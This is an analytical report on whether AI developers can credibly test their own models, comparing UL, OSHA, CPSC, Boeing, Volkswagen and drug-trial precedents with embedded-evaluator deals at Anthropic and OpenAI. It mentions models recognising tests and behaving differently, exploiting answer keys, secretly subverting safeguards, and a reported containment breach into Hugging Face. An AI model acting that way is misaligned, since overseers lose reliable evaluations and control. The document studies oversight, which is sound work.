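In several industries, the company that makes a product also tests it. This is closer to OpenAI's position when it tests its own models with Promptfoo than Moody's was, since Moody's rated bonds that other companies had issued. In the United States, the workplace safety agency doesn't let manufacturers certify their own equipment, the toy-safety agency allows self-certification under strict conditions, and the aviation and drug agencies depend on manufacturers' tests. The results have also varied, and ownership of the laboratory explains only part of the difference.

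### A laboratory that insurers backed

Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, grew out of the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago. Miles of new electrical wiring ran through flammable buildings, and fire insurers considered refusing coverage. They brought in an engineer, William Merrill, to inspect the wiring. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, Merrill opened a testing laboratory the next year with two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional insurers' organisations. Insurers would have to pay for fires caused by faulty lamps, so they wanted accurate tests and had little reason to favour one lamp maker over another.

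Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), an authorised history, says that some electrical manufacturers also backed the laboratory. In 1917 UL separated its finances from the insurers' national board and relied on fees from the manufacturers whose products it tested. This was an issuer-pays arrangement, like the one Moody's adopted half a century later. But manufacturers paid the fee whether their products passed or failed, and about half the products failed in this period.

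That failure rate suggests UL wasn't selling easy approvals. It had many clients, so it could risk annoying one, and its label was valuable partly because insurers trusted it. UL also inspected factories, retested products at least once a year and had councils of outside experts review its findings. The history doesn't include how many fires approved products caused, which would be better evidence of accuracy.

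UL's independence didn't protect the public from dangers it wasn't testing for. Its first official test, in 1894, found that a type of asbestos paper was fireproof but couldn't be considered an insulator. UL and other fire experts later helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools, but inhaling its fibres proved deadly. An AI evaluator with no stake in the result could likewise approve a model if nobody had thought to test for its worst fault.

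### Independence in workplace testing

Many American workplaces can use certain equipment only if a recognised laboratory has certified it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory* requires these laboratories to be "completely independent" of the equipment's makers and sellers, and of the employers who must use tested equipment. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the rule, presumes that a laboratory isn't independent if a manufacturer or a manufacturer's major owner holds more than 2% of it. OpenAI's full ownership of Promptfoo would far exceed that limit.

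The rule still lets manufacturers do some of the testing. OSHA's *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Clarification of the Types of Programs and Procedures* (1995) explains that an independent laboratory must control the analysis and the decision to certify, but may use a manufacturer's test data. For an initial period, the laboratory must watch the manufacturer's tests and repeat them in its own facility. After that, it must visit the site every year, review test records and retest random samples. OSHA found that laboratories had used some procedures of this kind for more than thirty years. It judged most of the procedures mature enough to keep products safe, but gave no accident figures to support this.

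OSHA doesn't allow laboratories to use manufacturers' data for equipment meant for hazardous locations, partly because many tests of that equipment involve subjective analysis. The same objection applies to much AI evaluation. A retest can show that a manufacturer misreported a temperature, but two honest graders may disagree about whether a chatbot's reply was harmful, so bias in a developer's grader is harder to prove.

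Ownership can also be difficult to monitor, as OSHA found with Curtis-Straus, a testing laboratory in Massachusetts. The inspection company Bureau Veritas bought the laboratory through a subsidiary in 2005. The main owner of Bureau Veritas was Wendel, a French investment company that also owned part of Legrand, which makes electrical products. According to OSHA's *Curtis-Straus LLC* (2014), the laboratory offered firewalls, outside audits and a compliance committee. OSHA still proposed to end the laboratory's recognition in 2011, because Wendel had ultimate control over it and OSHA lacked the resources to keep track of everything Wendel owned.

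OSHA renewed the recognition in 2014, almost ten years after Curtis-Straus applied. Wendel had sold its Legrand shares by then but still owned stakes in other manufacturers. Curtis-Straus therefore had to pay an outside monitor to make sure the laboratory didn't certify anything containing products or components from Wendel's companies. The laboratory also couldn't share board members with Wendel. OSHA accepted that the laboratory was still under commercial pressure but thought these conditions would control that pressure.

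The monitor also had to look for products from competitors of Wendel's companies, because OSHA feared that Wendel might press the laboratory to reject them. If the same conditions applied to Promptfoo, it could not certify OpenAI's models or competing models such as Claude and Gemini. But OSHA's rule applies to whoever certifies a product, and a bank that runs Promptfoo itself still decides whether its assistant is safe enough to launch.

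### Firewalled laboratories for children's products

The closest legal precedent for a developer-owned testing unit comes from toy safety law. In 2008 Congress required makers and importers of children's products to have a third-party laboratory test those products against federal safety rules. A laboratory that the manufacturer owns, manages or controls normally doesn't count as a third party. However, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which enforces the law, sets out an exception for "firewalled" laboratories in *Requirements Pertaining to Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2013). CPSC requires a laboratory to register as firewalled if a manufacturer of the products it will test owns 10% or more of it.

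CPSC's *Lab Accreditation* lists the conditions for accepting a manufacturer's own laboratory. The commission must find that accepting the laboratory would protect consumers at least as well as using an independent one. The laboratory must have procedures that protect its results from undue influence by the manufacturer or any other interested party. It must notify CPSC immediately of any attempt to hide or unduly influence a result, and people must be able to report such attempts to CPSC confidentially. The laboratory also needs the same technical accreditation as an independent one.

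Suppose a toy company's sales director tells a chemist in the company's laboratory to keep retesting a toy until the lead reading falls below the limit. The chemist can report this directly to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), and the laboratory must separately report it, even if a manager keeps quiet. Under 16 C.F.R. § 1107.24, the toy company must also have a written policy against undue influence, train the relevant staff, have them sign a statement that they took part in the training, and notify CPSC of any attempt at undue influence.

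Firewalled laboratories face a stricter approval process than independent ones. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, explains that they must submit organisational charts and their policies on undue influence. CPSC's staff check whether earlier safety violations involved products linked to the laboratory. A committee then makes a recommendation, and the commissioners vote. Laboratories must renew their approval every two years, but the committee does not review them again. Five commissioners voted when CPSC accepted four firewalled laboratories in 2010, but since August 2025 the agency has had only one commissioner, who has made the final decision alone.

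CPSC had accepted 702 laboratories by 15 September 2025. Of these, 606 were independent, 59 belonged to governments and 37 were firewalled.

Neither GAO's report nor CPSC's (2024) list of disciplined laboratories includes a failure at a firewalled laboratory. The list had two laboratories, both of which GAO describes as independent. A Chinese government body had penalised one for offences that included issuing false test reports. The other had put a different laboratory's address and emblem on about 690 reports over roughly ten years. In January 2026, CPSC (2026) withdrew its acceptance of four more laboratories in China for reasons that included unreliable or falsified reports. It isn't clear whether a manufacturer owned any of them.

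The firewalled laboratories' clean record is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because there are only 37 of them. Two failures among 606 independent laboratories is a rate of about 0.33%. At that rate, there would be an 88% chance of finding no failures among 37 laboratories. At ten times that rate, the chance would still be 29%. CPSC could also have missed some failures. According to GAO, outside parties supplied the information behind 19 of the 21 laboratory investigations that CPSC opened between 2014 and August 2025.

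The firewall is only one of the protections. CPSC accepts a laboratory only for particular tests and specifies how to carry them out. For example, a laboratory that uses X-rays to check a metal part for lead must measure at least three areas. One commenter asked CPSC to drop this requirement for a particular X-ray method, but it refused because one small area might not represent the whole part. Choosing how many areas to measure resembles choosing how many attempts an AI harness allows, and CPSC makes that choice, not the toy manufacturer. In Adan and colleagues' terms, the manufacturer has infrastructure authority but little design authority.

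Outsiders can also check the finished toy. CPSC's investigators use handheld devices at ports to screen children's products for lead and other toxic substances, and the agency carried out nearly 52,000 port examinations of all kinds in the 2024 financial year. Although it checks only a small share of what enters the country, a laboratory that regularly falsified lead readings would risk being caught with every shipment.

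### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft, but has long allowed manufacturers' employees to do some of this work on its behalf. Under the older system, the FAA appointed these employees individually and they reported to its engineers. In 2009, Boeing moved to a newer system in which it chose the employees and they reported to its own managers, although they were still supposed to represent the FAA.

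Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. In the original design, a faulty reading from one sensor could trigger it. This happened on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing had found evidence of the danger years earlier. The House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a 2012 simulator session. The pilot considered the outcome catastrophic. Some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the result but didn't tell the agency.

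Boeing later made MCAS more powerful. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, it admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA group responsible for pilot training about this change. One of the two stood trial, and a jury acquitted him. The main weakness here was the FAA's dependence on Boeing's employees to pass on information the company had, rather than the tests themselves.

The committee also obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey of employees who did this work, in which 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A right to report pressure, like the one in the toy rules, is of limited use to people who expect their employer to punish them for using it.

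Manufacturers' employees had helped certify aircraft for decades while flying became much safer, so this kind of delegation doesn't always fail. They also know the aircraft better than a regulator can. The change in who supervised them probably made it harder for them to report bad news, but one aircraft programme isn't enough to prove that. Congress evidently thought supervision mattered, because in 2020 it gave the FAA power to approve the people Boeing chose and made it unlawful for company supervisors to interfere with them.

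Boeing's case is also a reason not to rely on a developer's reputation. Like the frequent seller in Strausz's model, Boeing sold aircraft continually and had a lot to lose. The crashes cost it roughly $20 billion, but the prospect of such losses didn't lead it to give the FAA the simulator result. Managers who withhold a result may not think they are risking the company's future, especially if they think the product is safe.

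### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that Volkswagen had fitted nearly half a million diesel cars in America with software that detected official emissions tests. In these tests, the car stands on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. The software turned the emission controls fully on when measurements such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running matched a test. In normal driving, it reduced the controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

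Car makers run most of the official American emissions tests themselves, and the EPA repeats some of them. But an outside laboratory using the same procedure would have got the same false result. Two Volkswagens passed the standard test in a laboratory belonging to California's air regulator, yet emitted between 5 and 35 times the limit when researchers at West Virginia University drove them on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

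A language model can also behave differently when it recognises a test. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed their cars to do this, but a model might learn to do it if its training rewarded it for behaving well in situations that looked like tests. Selling Promptfoo to a neutral owner wouldn't solve the problem, because a model could still recognise the tool's attacks. Testers would need tasks that look like ordinary use, or records of what the model does after release. The European Union took a similar approach with cars, requiring a road test for new car models since 2017.

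### Drug makers and their own trials

Drug companies fund about 70% of clinical trials, and a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average. Regulators set rules for the evidence and review the results before approving a drug. In the trials discussed here, patients were randomly assigned to treatments, and neither they nor the people assessing them were supposed to know who received which treatment. These safeguards leave sponsors fewer ways to influence a result than AI developers have when they test their own models.

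Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, measured how much the sponsor still affects a drug's reported efficacy. Companies tend to fund more effective drugs and to test them against weaker competitors, so Oostrom compared trials that tested the same combinations of drugs but had different sponsors. For example, the drug company Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

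The same pattern held across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. On average, a drug outperformed the placebo or the least effective drug in its trial by 0.35 standard deviations. Sponsorship by the drug's own maker raised this advantage by 0.17 standard deviations, or 49% of the average. Oostrom counted a drug as sponsored if its maker funded the trial or had certain other ties to it, such as an author who worked for the company. Excluding cases where the only tie was an author's declared conflict of interest reduced the effect to 0.15.

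In trials of the antidepressant paroxetine that its maker sponsored, 47% of patients on the drug responded to treatment, compared with 31% on a placebo. In the other trials, 25% responded to paroxetine and 23% to the placebo. The drug's advantage over the placebo was 16 percentage points in the sponsored trials and two points in the others.

Oostrom found a sponsor effect of 39% among drug pairs with at least one trial that had no industry sponsor. The effect was 83% when the comparison used only differences between industry-funded trials, where one company may want a drug to win and another may want it to lose. The second comparison may be more relevant to AI developers, who often compare their models with rivals' models in launch announcements.

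Most of the effect seems to come from companies leaving some trials unpublished. Oostrom had data on 77 unpublished trials, and adding them reduced the effect by 20%, but many more were missing. Oostrom's data contained results for only 23% of 163 antidepressant trials that researchers had registered between 2006 and 2010.

Oostrom used this figure to estimate how much the missing trials would change the result. If each unpublished trial in the data stood for four similar trials, including them all would reduce the sponsor effect by about 50%. If there were three missing trials for every trial in the data, published or not, and they resembled the known unpublished trials, the reduction would be about 90%. These estimates are very uncertain because nobody can check whether the missing trials were similar. The differences in trial design that Oostrom could measure, such as dose, length and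 patients' age, explained only about 4% of the effect, although the margin of error extends to 45%.

A company can therefore run every trial properly and still mislead doctors by choosing which ones to publish, much as an AI developer can mislead people by reporting only the best of several private scores.

Leading medical journals began requiring trials to be registered in advance in 2005, and the sponsor effect was significantly smaller afterwards. It was also smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, though the evidence for that difference is weaker. Registration may not explain the whole decline, because attitudes to openness were changing at the same time and a 2007 American law required companies to report many results.

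Registration doesn't guarantee publication. The trials with missing results in Oostrom's estimate were all registered, and fewer than half of the trials covered by the 2007 law complied with it. But a register shows doctors that a trial took place, so they can ask why they haven't seen the result. Customers of AI companies usually have no similar register of evaluations.

### When in-house testing held up

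| Product | Who ran the tests | Who set the method | How outsiders could check | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace equipment tested by its maker | The manufacturer | Mainly standards bodies | An independent laboratory retested samples | OSHA judged most arrangements mature |
| Toys tested in a firewalled laboratory | The manufacturer's laboratory | CPSC | Anyone could buy the toy and test it | No firewalled laboratory on CPSC's 2024 list |
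| Boeing 737 MAX | Mostly Boeing | The FAA and Boeing | The FAA relied heavily on Boeing's information | Two fatal crashes |
| Volkswagen diesel cars | Mostly Volkswagen | Regulators, who published it | Researchers could measure exhaust on the road | Cars passed for years before researchers exposed them |
| Psychiatric drugs | Mostly drug companies | The sponsor, under regulators' rules | Researchers could compare trials with different sponsors | Drugs looked better in their makers' trials |

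In-house testing seems to have worked best when an outsider set the method and could cheaply repeat the test on the finished product. It also helped if the result was a measurement, such as the amount of lead in a toy, and if the outsider could refuse or withdraw approval. But the evidence from workplace equipment and toys is mostly an absence of known failures, which is less convincing than a low measured error rate.

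Random retests are good at catching routine cheating. If a manufacturer falsifies 5% of its results and an outside laboratory repeats 30 of the tests at random, there is about a 79% chance that the sample will include at least one false result. If the manufacturer falsifies only 1%, the chance falls to 26%. Retests are even less useful when a company hides a single important finding, as Boeing did with the simulator session, because the finding may never reach the records the outsider samples. To learn of such a finding, an outsider needs access to the company's internal records or an employee willing to speak up.

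A bank's ordinary Promptfoo test meets several of these conditions, since the bank can repeat it with another tool. A developer's safety claim about an unreleased model is more like the 737 MAX case, because the people who know about an alarming result work for the company that wants to release the model.

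## Safeguards that leave the developer owning the tools

In-house testing of toys and workplace equipment seems to have worked best when an outsider set the method and could repeat the test. A developer could give outsiders much of that power over an AI evaluation without selling its tools. It could open its code, let someone else keep part of the test, or bring evaluators into its offices and let them publish what they find. Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing in evaluators on those terms in autumn 2026.

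### Open code and full logs

If a developer publishes its harness and grader, outsiders can see when a new version lowers a pass mark or drops an attack. Logs of every prompt, answer, action and verdict also let them recount the score. In the earlier example, a model completed 60 of 100 tasks but had found the answer key for 15 of them. A reader who picked ten of the 60 transcripts at random would get at least one of those 15 about 96% of the time.

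Logs cover only the runs that the developer releases, so it can withhold bad runs. Open code is also an incomplete safeguard when part of a tool runs on its owner's servers, as many of Promptfoo's attacks do, because the owner can change that part without changing the public code.

Openness also has drawbacks. Developers can train on published tasks, which helped make SWE-bench Verified useless. Published logs can expose customers' data or give criminals working attacks, and a developer could not reasonably publish every transcript from a test about building weapons.

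Even supporters of openness sometimes withhold details. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside scientists may have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but should be able to judge the evidence for themselves. Cotra works at METR, which described its methods for investigating a security breach at Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, but left out its prompts and code. An agreed list of what to disclose would make such omissions easier to spot. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes reporting principles for both developers and outside evaluators.

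### Test plans fixed in advance

Before testing, a developer can deposit a plan with an outsider that lists the model version, tasks, harness settings, grader, pass mark and number of runs. If the tasks have to stay secret, the developer can publish a hash of the task file, a short string of characters calculated from its contents. Changing even one task would change the string, so an outsider who later sees the file can confirm that the developer hasn't altered it.

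Publishing a fixed plan in advance makes it harder for a developer to report only the best of ten versions, or to choose a harness after seeing the scores. Readers can also see from the plan that a result is due, which they need to know before they can treat a missing result as a bad sign. Drug trials are the closest precedent, and registration seems to have reduced sponsors' influence on them without ending it.

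A developer could bias the plan itself by trying five draft tests in private and registering the one its model passes most easily. Registering the plan before training ends would make this harder, but a test written that early might miss unexpected abilities.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) recommends that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. For example, a developer might assume that it has considered every important threat, that its test tasks are a good stand-in for the real danger, and that its testers have drawn out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions well. Stating them would still let critics dispute them before anyone knows the result.

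The main drawback of setting a test plan in advance is reduced flexibility, since an evaluator who notices something odd on the second day should pursue it. The plan can allow this if the final report separates the planned tests from those added later.

### Tasks that an outsider keeps

A developer can't train on tasks it has never seen. If its model does much better on tasks the developer has seen than on similar ones an outsider has withheld, the developer has probably gained from seeing them. But the outsider needs many tasks to show this. With 50 held-out FrontierMath problems, a gap had to reach about 13 percentage points before it clearly wasn't luck. For a model that solves a quarter of the problems, Epoch AI would need nearly 580 problems that OpenAI had seen and as many that it hadn't to make a five-point gap as clear, and Epoch AI needed a sponsor to pay for the first 300.

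The tasks also don't stay secret for long, because an outsider who tests a model on the developer's servers sends the tasks to the developer. The developer can promise to delete them, or the outsider can use each task only once. An outsider with 600 tasks who used 100 on each new model would run out after six models. Running the model on the outsider's own machines would protect the tasks, but developers are reluctant to let a valuable model leave their control.

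A few reviewers could sign a confidentiality agreement and check the secret tasks for mistakes. It also matters who writes the tasks, because if the developer wrote them all and gave some to an outsider to keep, the secret tasks will have the same gaps as the rest.

### Checking a tool against planted faults

Testers can check whether a tool favours its owner by planting faults in AI assistants. Suppose they build 50 faulty assistants on an OpenAI model and 50 with the same faults on Claude, and the tool catches 45 of the faults in the Claude assistants but only 35 in the OpenAI ones. If the tool were equally good at both, chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. A result of 45 against 40 would be inconclusive, because chance would produce a gap that large about 16% of the time. The testers should also include some assistants with no planted fault, because otherwise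 a tool that flags everything would get a perfect score.

Anyone who can run the tool can plant faults to test it without its owner's help, and ideally without the owner knowing. But testers can plant only the faults they think of. They can easily give an assistant access to the wrong customer's account, but imitating a model that has learned to behave well whenever it recognises a test is much harder, and planting such a fault inside a closed model would require the developer's cooperation. The check also takes engineers' time, and they have to repeat it when the tool changes, though several companies that use the same tool could share the work.

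### The value of a second tool

Suppose a bank tests its assistant with tool A, which finds 40 faults, and then with tool B, which finds 30. Both tools found 20 of the same faults, so the bank now knows of 50. It can also estimate how many faults both tools missed. Tool A found 20 of tool B's 30 faults, or two-thirds. If tool A found two-thirds of all the faults, then its 40 are two-thirds of 60:

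40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

That leaves ten faults unfound. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next. Even if the two tools work independently, the estimate has a standard error of about five, so there could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 20 unfound faults.

A bigger problem is that the tools probably don't find faults independently. The calculation assumes that tool A is as likely to find a fault that tool B missed as one that tool B found. But both tools tend to find the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones.

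Suppose the assistant has 140 faults, 20 easy to find and 120 hard. Tool A finds all 20 easy faults and 20 hard ones. Tool B finds 18 easy faults and 12 hard ones, and tool A finds only two of those 12. Tool A has again found 40 faults and tool B 30, with 20 in common, so the bank still estimates a total of 60. The tools have found 50 different faults between them, so 90 remain unfound, rather than the ten the estimate implies. Faults that neither tool tests for don't affect the estimate, however many there are.

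The estimate can also be too high. If tool A specialises in hidden instructions and tool B in ordinary chat, few faults will be found by both, even if together they find nearly everything. But two general-purpose tools are more likely to miss the same faults, especially if both use GPT-5 to write their attacks. That makes the estimate too low, so the bank should usually treat ten as a minimum.

A second tool is most useful when its owner has different interests. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Anthropic said that no single team could explore every useful test scenario. A rival also has a commercial reason to look for faults that a model's developer would prefer not to find. But the exercise was voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad result could have declined to take part.

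Running two tools can roughly double the cost of testing. Someone also has to identify duplicate faults, because the tools may report the same leak in different words.

### The right to publish

The public learns nothing from these checks if the developer can suppress the results. Epoch AI could correct OpenAI's headline score for o3 because its contract let it publish its own score. A guaranteed right to publish stops a developer from suppressing an evaluator's findings, but it doesn't help if the developer never let the evaluator see the problem. The right also makes outside evaluation riskier for developers, so some may offer less access.

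Developers have a fair reason to ask for some delay before a flaw is published, because early publication helps attackers. Security researchers often wait for a repair for the same reason. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. But the delay needs a limit. If a developer gets 90 days and launches the model on day 30, customers use it for 60 days without knowing about the flaw. There is much less reason to delay a general conclusion, such as that a company's monitoring is weak, if it gives attackers no useful details.

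### Anthropic's terms for METR and its other evaluators

These safeguards work best for a finished model or a tool that outsiders can run. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers arise earlier, while a company is training a model or using it internally. Its main example is the breach in which OpenAI's models broke out of containment and got into Hugging Face. Apollo argues that testing the final version of a model couldn't have caught this. To study such risks, outsiders need to see the company's training records and monitoring.

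In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment, with about the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions only within categories defined in advance, but it decides what belongs in each category.

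As written, this is narrower than the right to remove any non-public information, which Anthropic used on METR's November report. How much narrower it is in practice depends on how Anthropic interprets the categories. An outside referee who read both versions of a report could settle disputes over that interpretation without making the secrets public.

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic names SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and Accenture, and says it is in early talks with Hugging Face. It is reasonable for Anthropic to be somewhat cautious with a firm it hasn't worked with before. But readers of a favourable Accenture report would have to allow for both its other business with Anthropic and its weaker right to publish.

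### OpenAI's terms for its four evaluators

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that evaluators would get desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. Ten days later, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, the company had named no partner and set no terms for access. The agreements it announced in November were narrower than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms for Apollo, Goodfire and METR, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its own:

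| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it will assess | Tools and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models, saved versions from training, and training and monitoring records | Whether models secretly work against their developers | OpenAI provides tools and computing power |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models | Problems that arise during training | Goodfire's own platform |
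| METR | Records and saved versions from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's secure environment |
| Transluce | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many past transcripts | How good OpenAI's alignment tests are | OpenAI's devices and computing power, with some of Transluce's tools |

METR has the clearest freedom over method, since it sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments. But it can do so only within one training run, so its assessment wouldn't cover any worse behaviour in a smaller run. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals, so readers will at least know what it couldn't examine.

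The rules on talking to staff are stricter. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

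Requiring the company's approval before an employee talks to an evaluator protects secrets, but it could discourage the employees the evaluator most needs to hear from. An employee who fears the consequences of speaking up, as some did at Boeing, may not want the company to know about the conversation beforehand.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. If the logs are missing and OpenAI won't confirm this, Apollo can't report the outage, but it can tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

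OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce covers intellectual property and "other non-public information". Both evaluators can explain how redactions affected their conclusions. OpenAI can also ask its evaluators to delay publication.

Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models that matter most to Apollo's argument for embedding evaluators. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board is to receive Transluce's complete report and could act on those findings, but customers and rival developers wouldn't see them.

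Goodfire's work is harder to count as an independent evaluation. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its work to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

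### How the agreements compare with the evaluators' own conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on minimum conditions in September 2026, with more than 100 signatories. Several of them work for METR, Transluce or SecureBio, so they have experienced poor terms themselves and stand to benefit if terms improve.

The letter calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the companies they evaluate. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can operate without developers' fees. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on its evaluation. Accenture does not meet the letter's standard because it does business with Anthropic.

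OpenAI does better on the letter's call for several evaluators with different expertise. But the four evaluators have largely separate assignments, so they will produce few findings that readers can compare. If OpenAI had two of them examine the same training run, the overlap between their findings would help readers estimate how much both had missed.

The letter would allow redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. OpenAI's right to request redaction of any non-public information in Transluce's report is broader, and the ban on results about internal models is broader still. Transluce does have the direct route to a board committee that the letter recommends.

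The letter also asks for protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and for access equal to that of senior employees who do similar work. Transluce's published terms give it a way to appeal OpenAI's decisions but no protection from retaliation. Anthropic's terms for METR come close to meeting the access standard, while Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. Apollo's own project is fairly well resourced. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. That is 24 person-months, nearly four times what METR spent on its study of Anthropic's research. It is less clear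 whether evaluators' findings will affect decisions. Transluce, for example, can take its concerns to the board committee, but its terms don't let it delay a release.

### Whether access produces evidence

Giving an evaluator a desk, a badge and a laptop does not ensure that the evaluation produces anything outsiders can judge. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this objection in its title. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that evaluators need expertise suited to the system, that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model).

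Apollo responds by organising each assessment around specific safety claims that an evaluator can try to disprove. One such claim at OpenAI is that models haven't tried to subvert their developers' safeguards during internal use. Suppose Apollo reads 3,000 transcripts chosen at random, would recognise any attempt, and finds none. It could then be 95% confident that attempts occur in fewer than one transcript in 1,000. But if OpenAI had a million transcripts, they could still include almost 1,000 attempts. Apollo could find rare attempts more efficiently by searching for suspicious behaviour, but only if it knew what to search for.

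Cotra doubts that checking claims should be the priority. Developers' current claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and no company's claims cover all the important questions. Cotra would prefer evaluators to work more like scientists, who form their own hypotheses, look for evidence in many ways and publish as much of it as they can.

Under Apollo's approach, a developer can't easily redefine success after seeing the results. But the claims may leave out the most serious problem, and Cotra's approach gives evaluators a better chance of finding it. An evaluator could test the agreed claims first and reserve part of its time for questions the developer didn't suggest.

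### Access that the developer can withdraw

Anthropic has compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners. The comparison fails in one important respect, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners. SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

OpenAI has similar power over Transluce. It approves the staff who take part and decides whether they get more access. The two organisations also plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. Transluce may therefore write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement to the broader assessment, which would give it a reason to soften its wording.

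Openly withdrawing an evaluator's access would hurt a developer's reputation. If Anthropic expelled METR a week after a critical report, journalists would conclude that it was retaliating. A developer could retaliate less visibly by answering requests slowly or declining to renew an agreement. Transluce's plan to publish refused requests would expose some of this, but not a decision to invite a different evaluator next time.

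A contract could limit the developer's control over an evaluation by running for a fixed term and letting the developer end it early only for listed reasons, such as a security breach. If the work did end early, the evaluator could keep the right to publish what it had already found and to say who ended it. Transluce's published terms don't cover what happens if OpenAI stops the pilot early. Clauses on early termination would protect an assessment that had already begun, but the developer would still decide whether to allow another one.

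## Safeguards that change who owns, chooses or pays

An evaluator that works in a developer's office and has a contractual right to publish still depends on the developer to invite it back. A government could end that dependence by choosing the evaluator and paying it from a fund that developers finance but don't control. It could also bar developers from owning the tools used to produce official findings. The strongest evidence on choosing and paying evaluators this way comes from audits of factory pollution in India.

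### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to get a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, whose job was to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. Auditors could lose their licence for false reports, and couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and measuring a textile plant's pollution properly cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

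*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which the researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories. They randomly chose about half the factories for the new system and left the rest under the old rules. The researchers assigned each factory in the new system an auditor at random, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

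At that rate of checking, an auditor who invented readings at ten factories would have about an 89% chance of a repeat visit to at least one of them.

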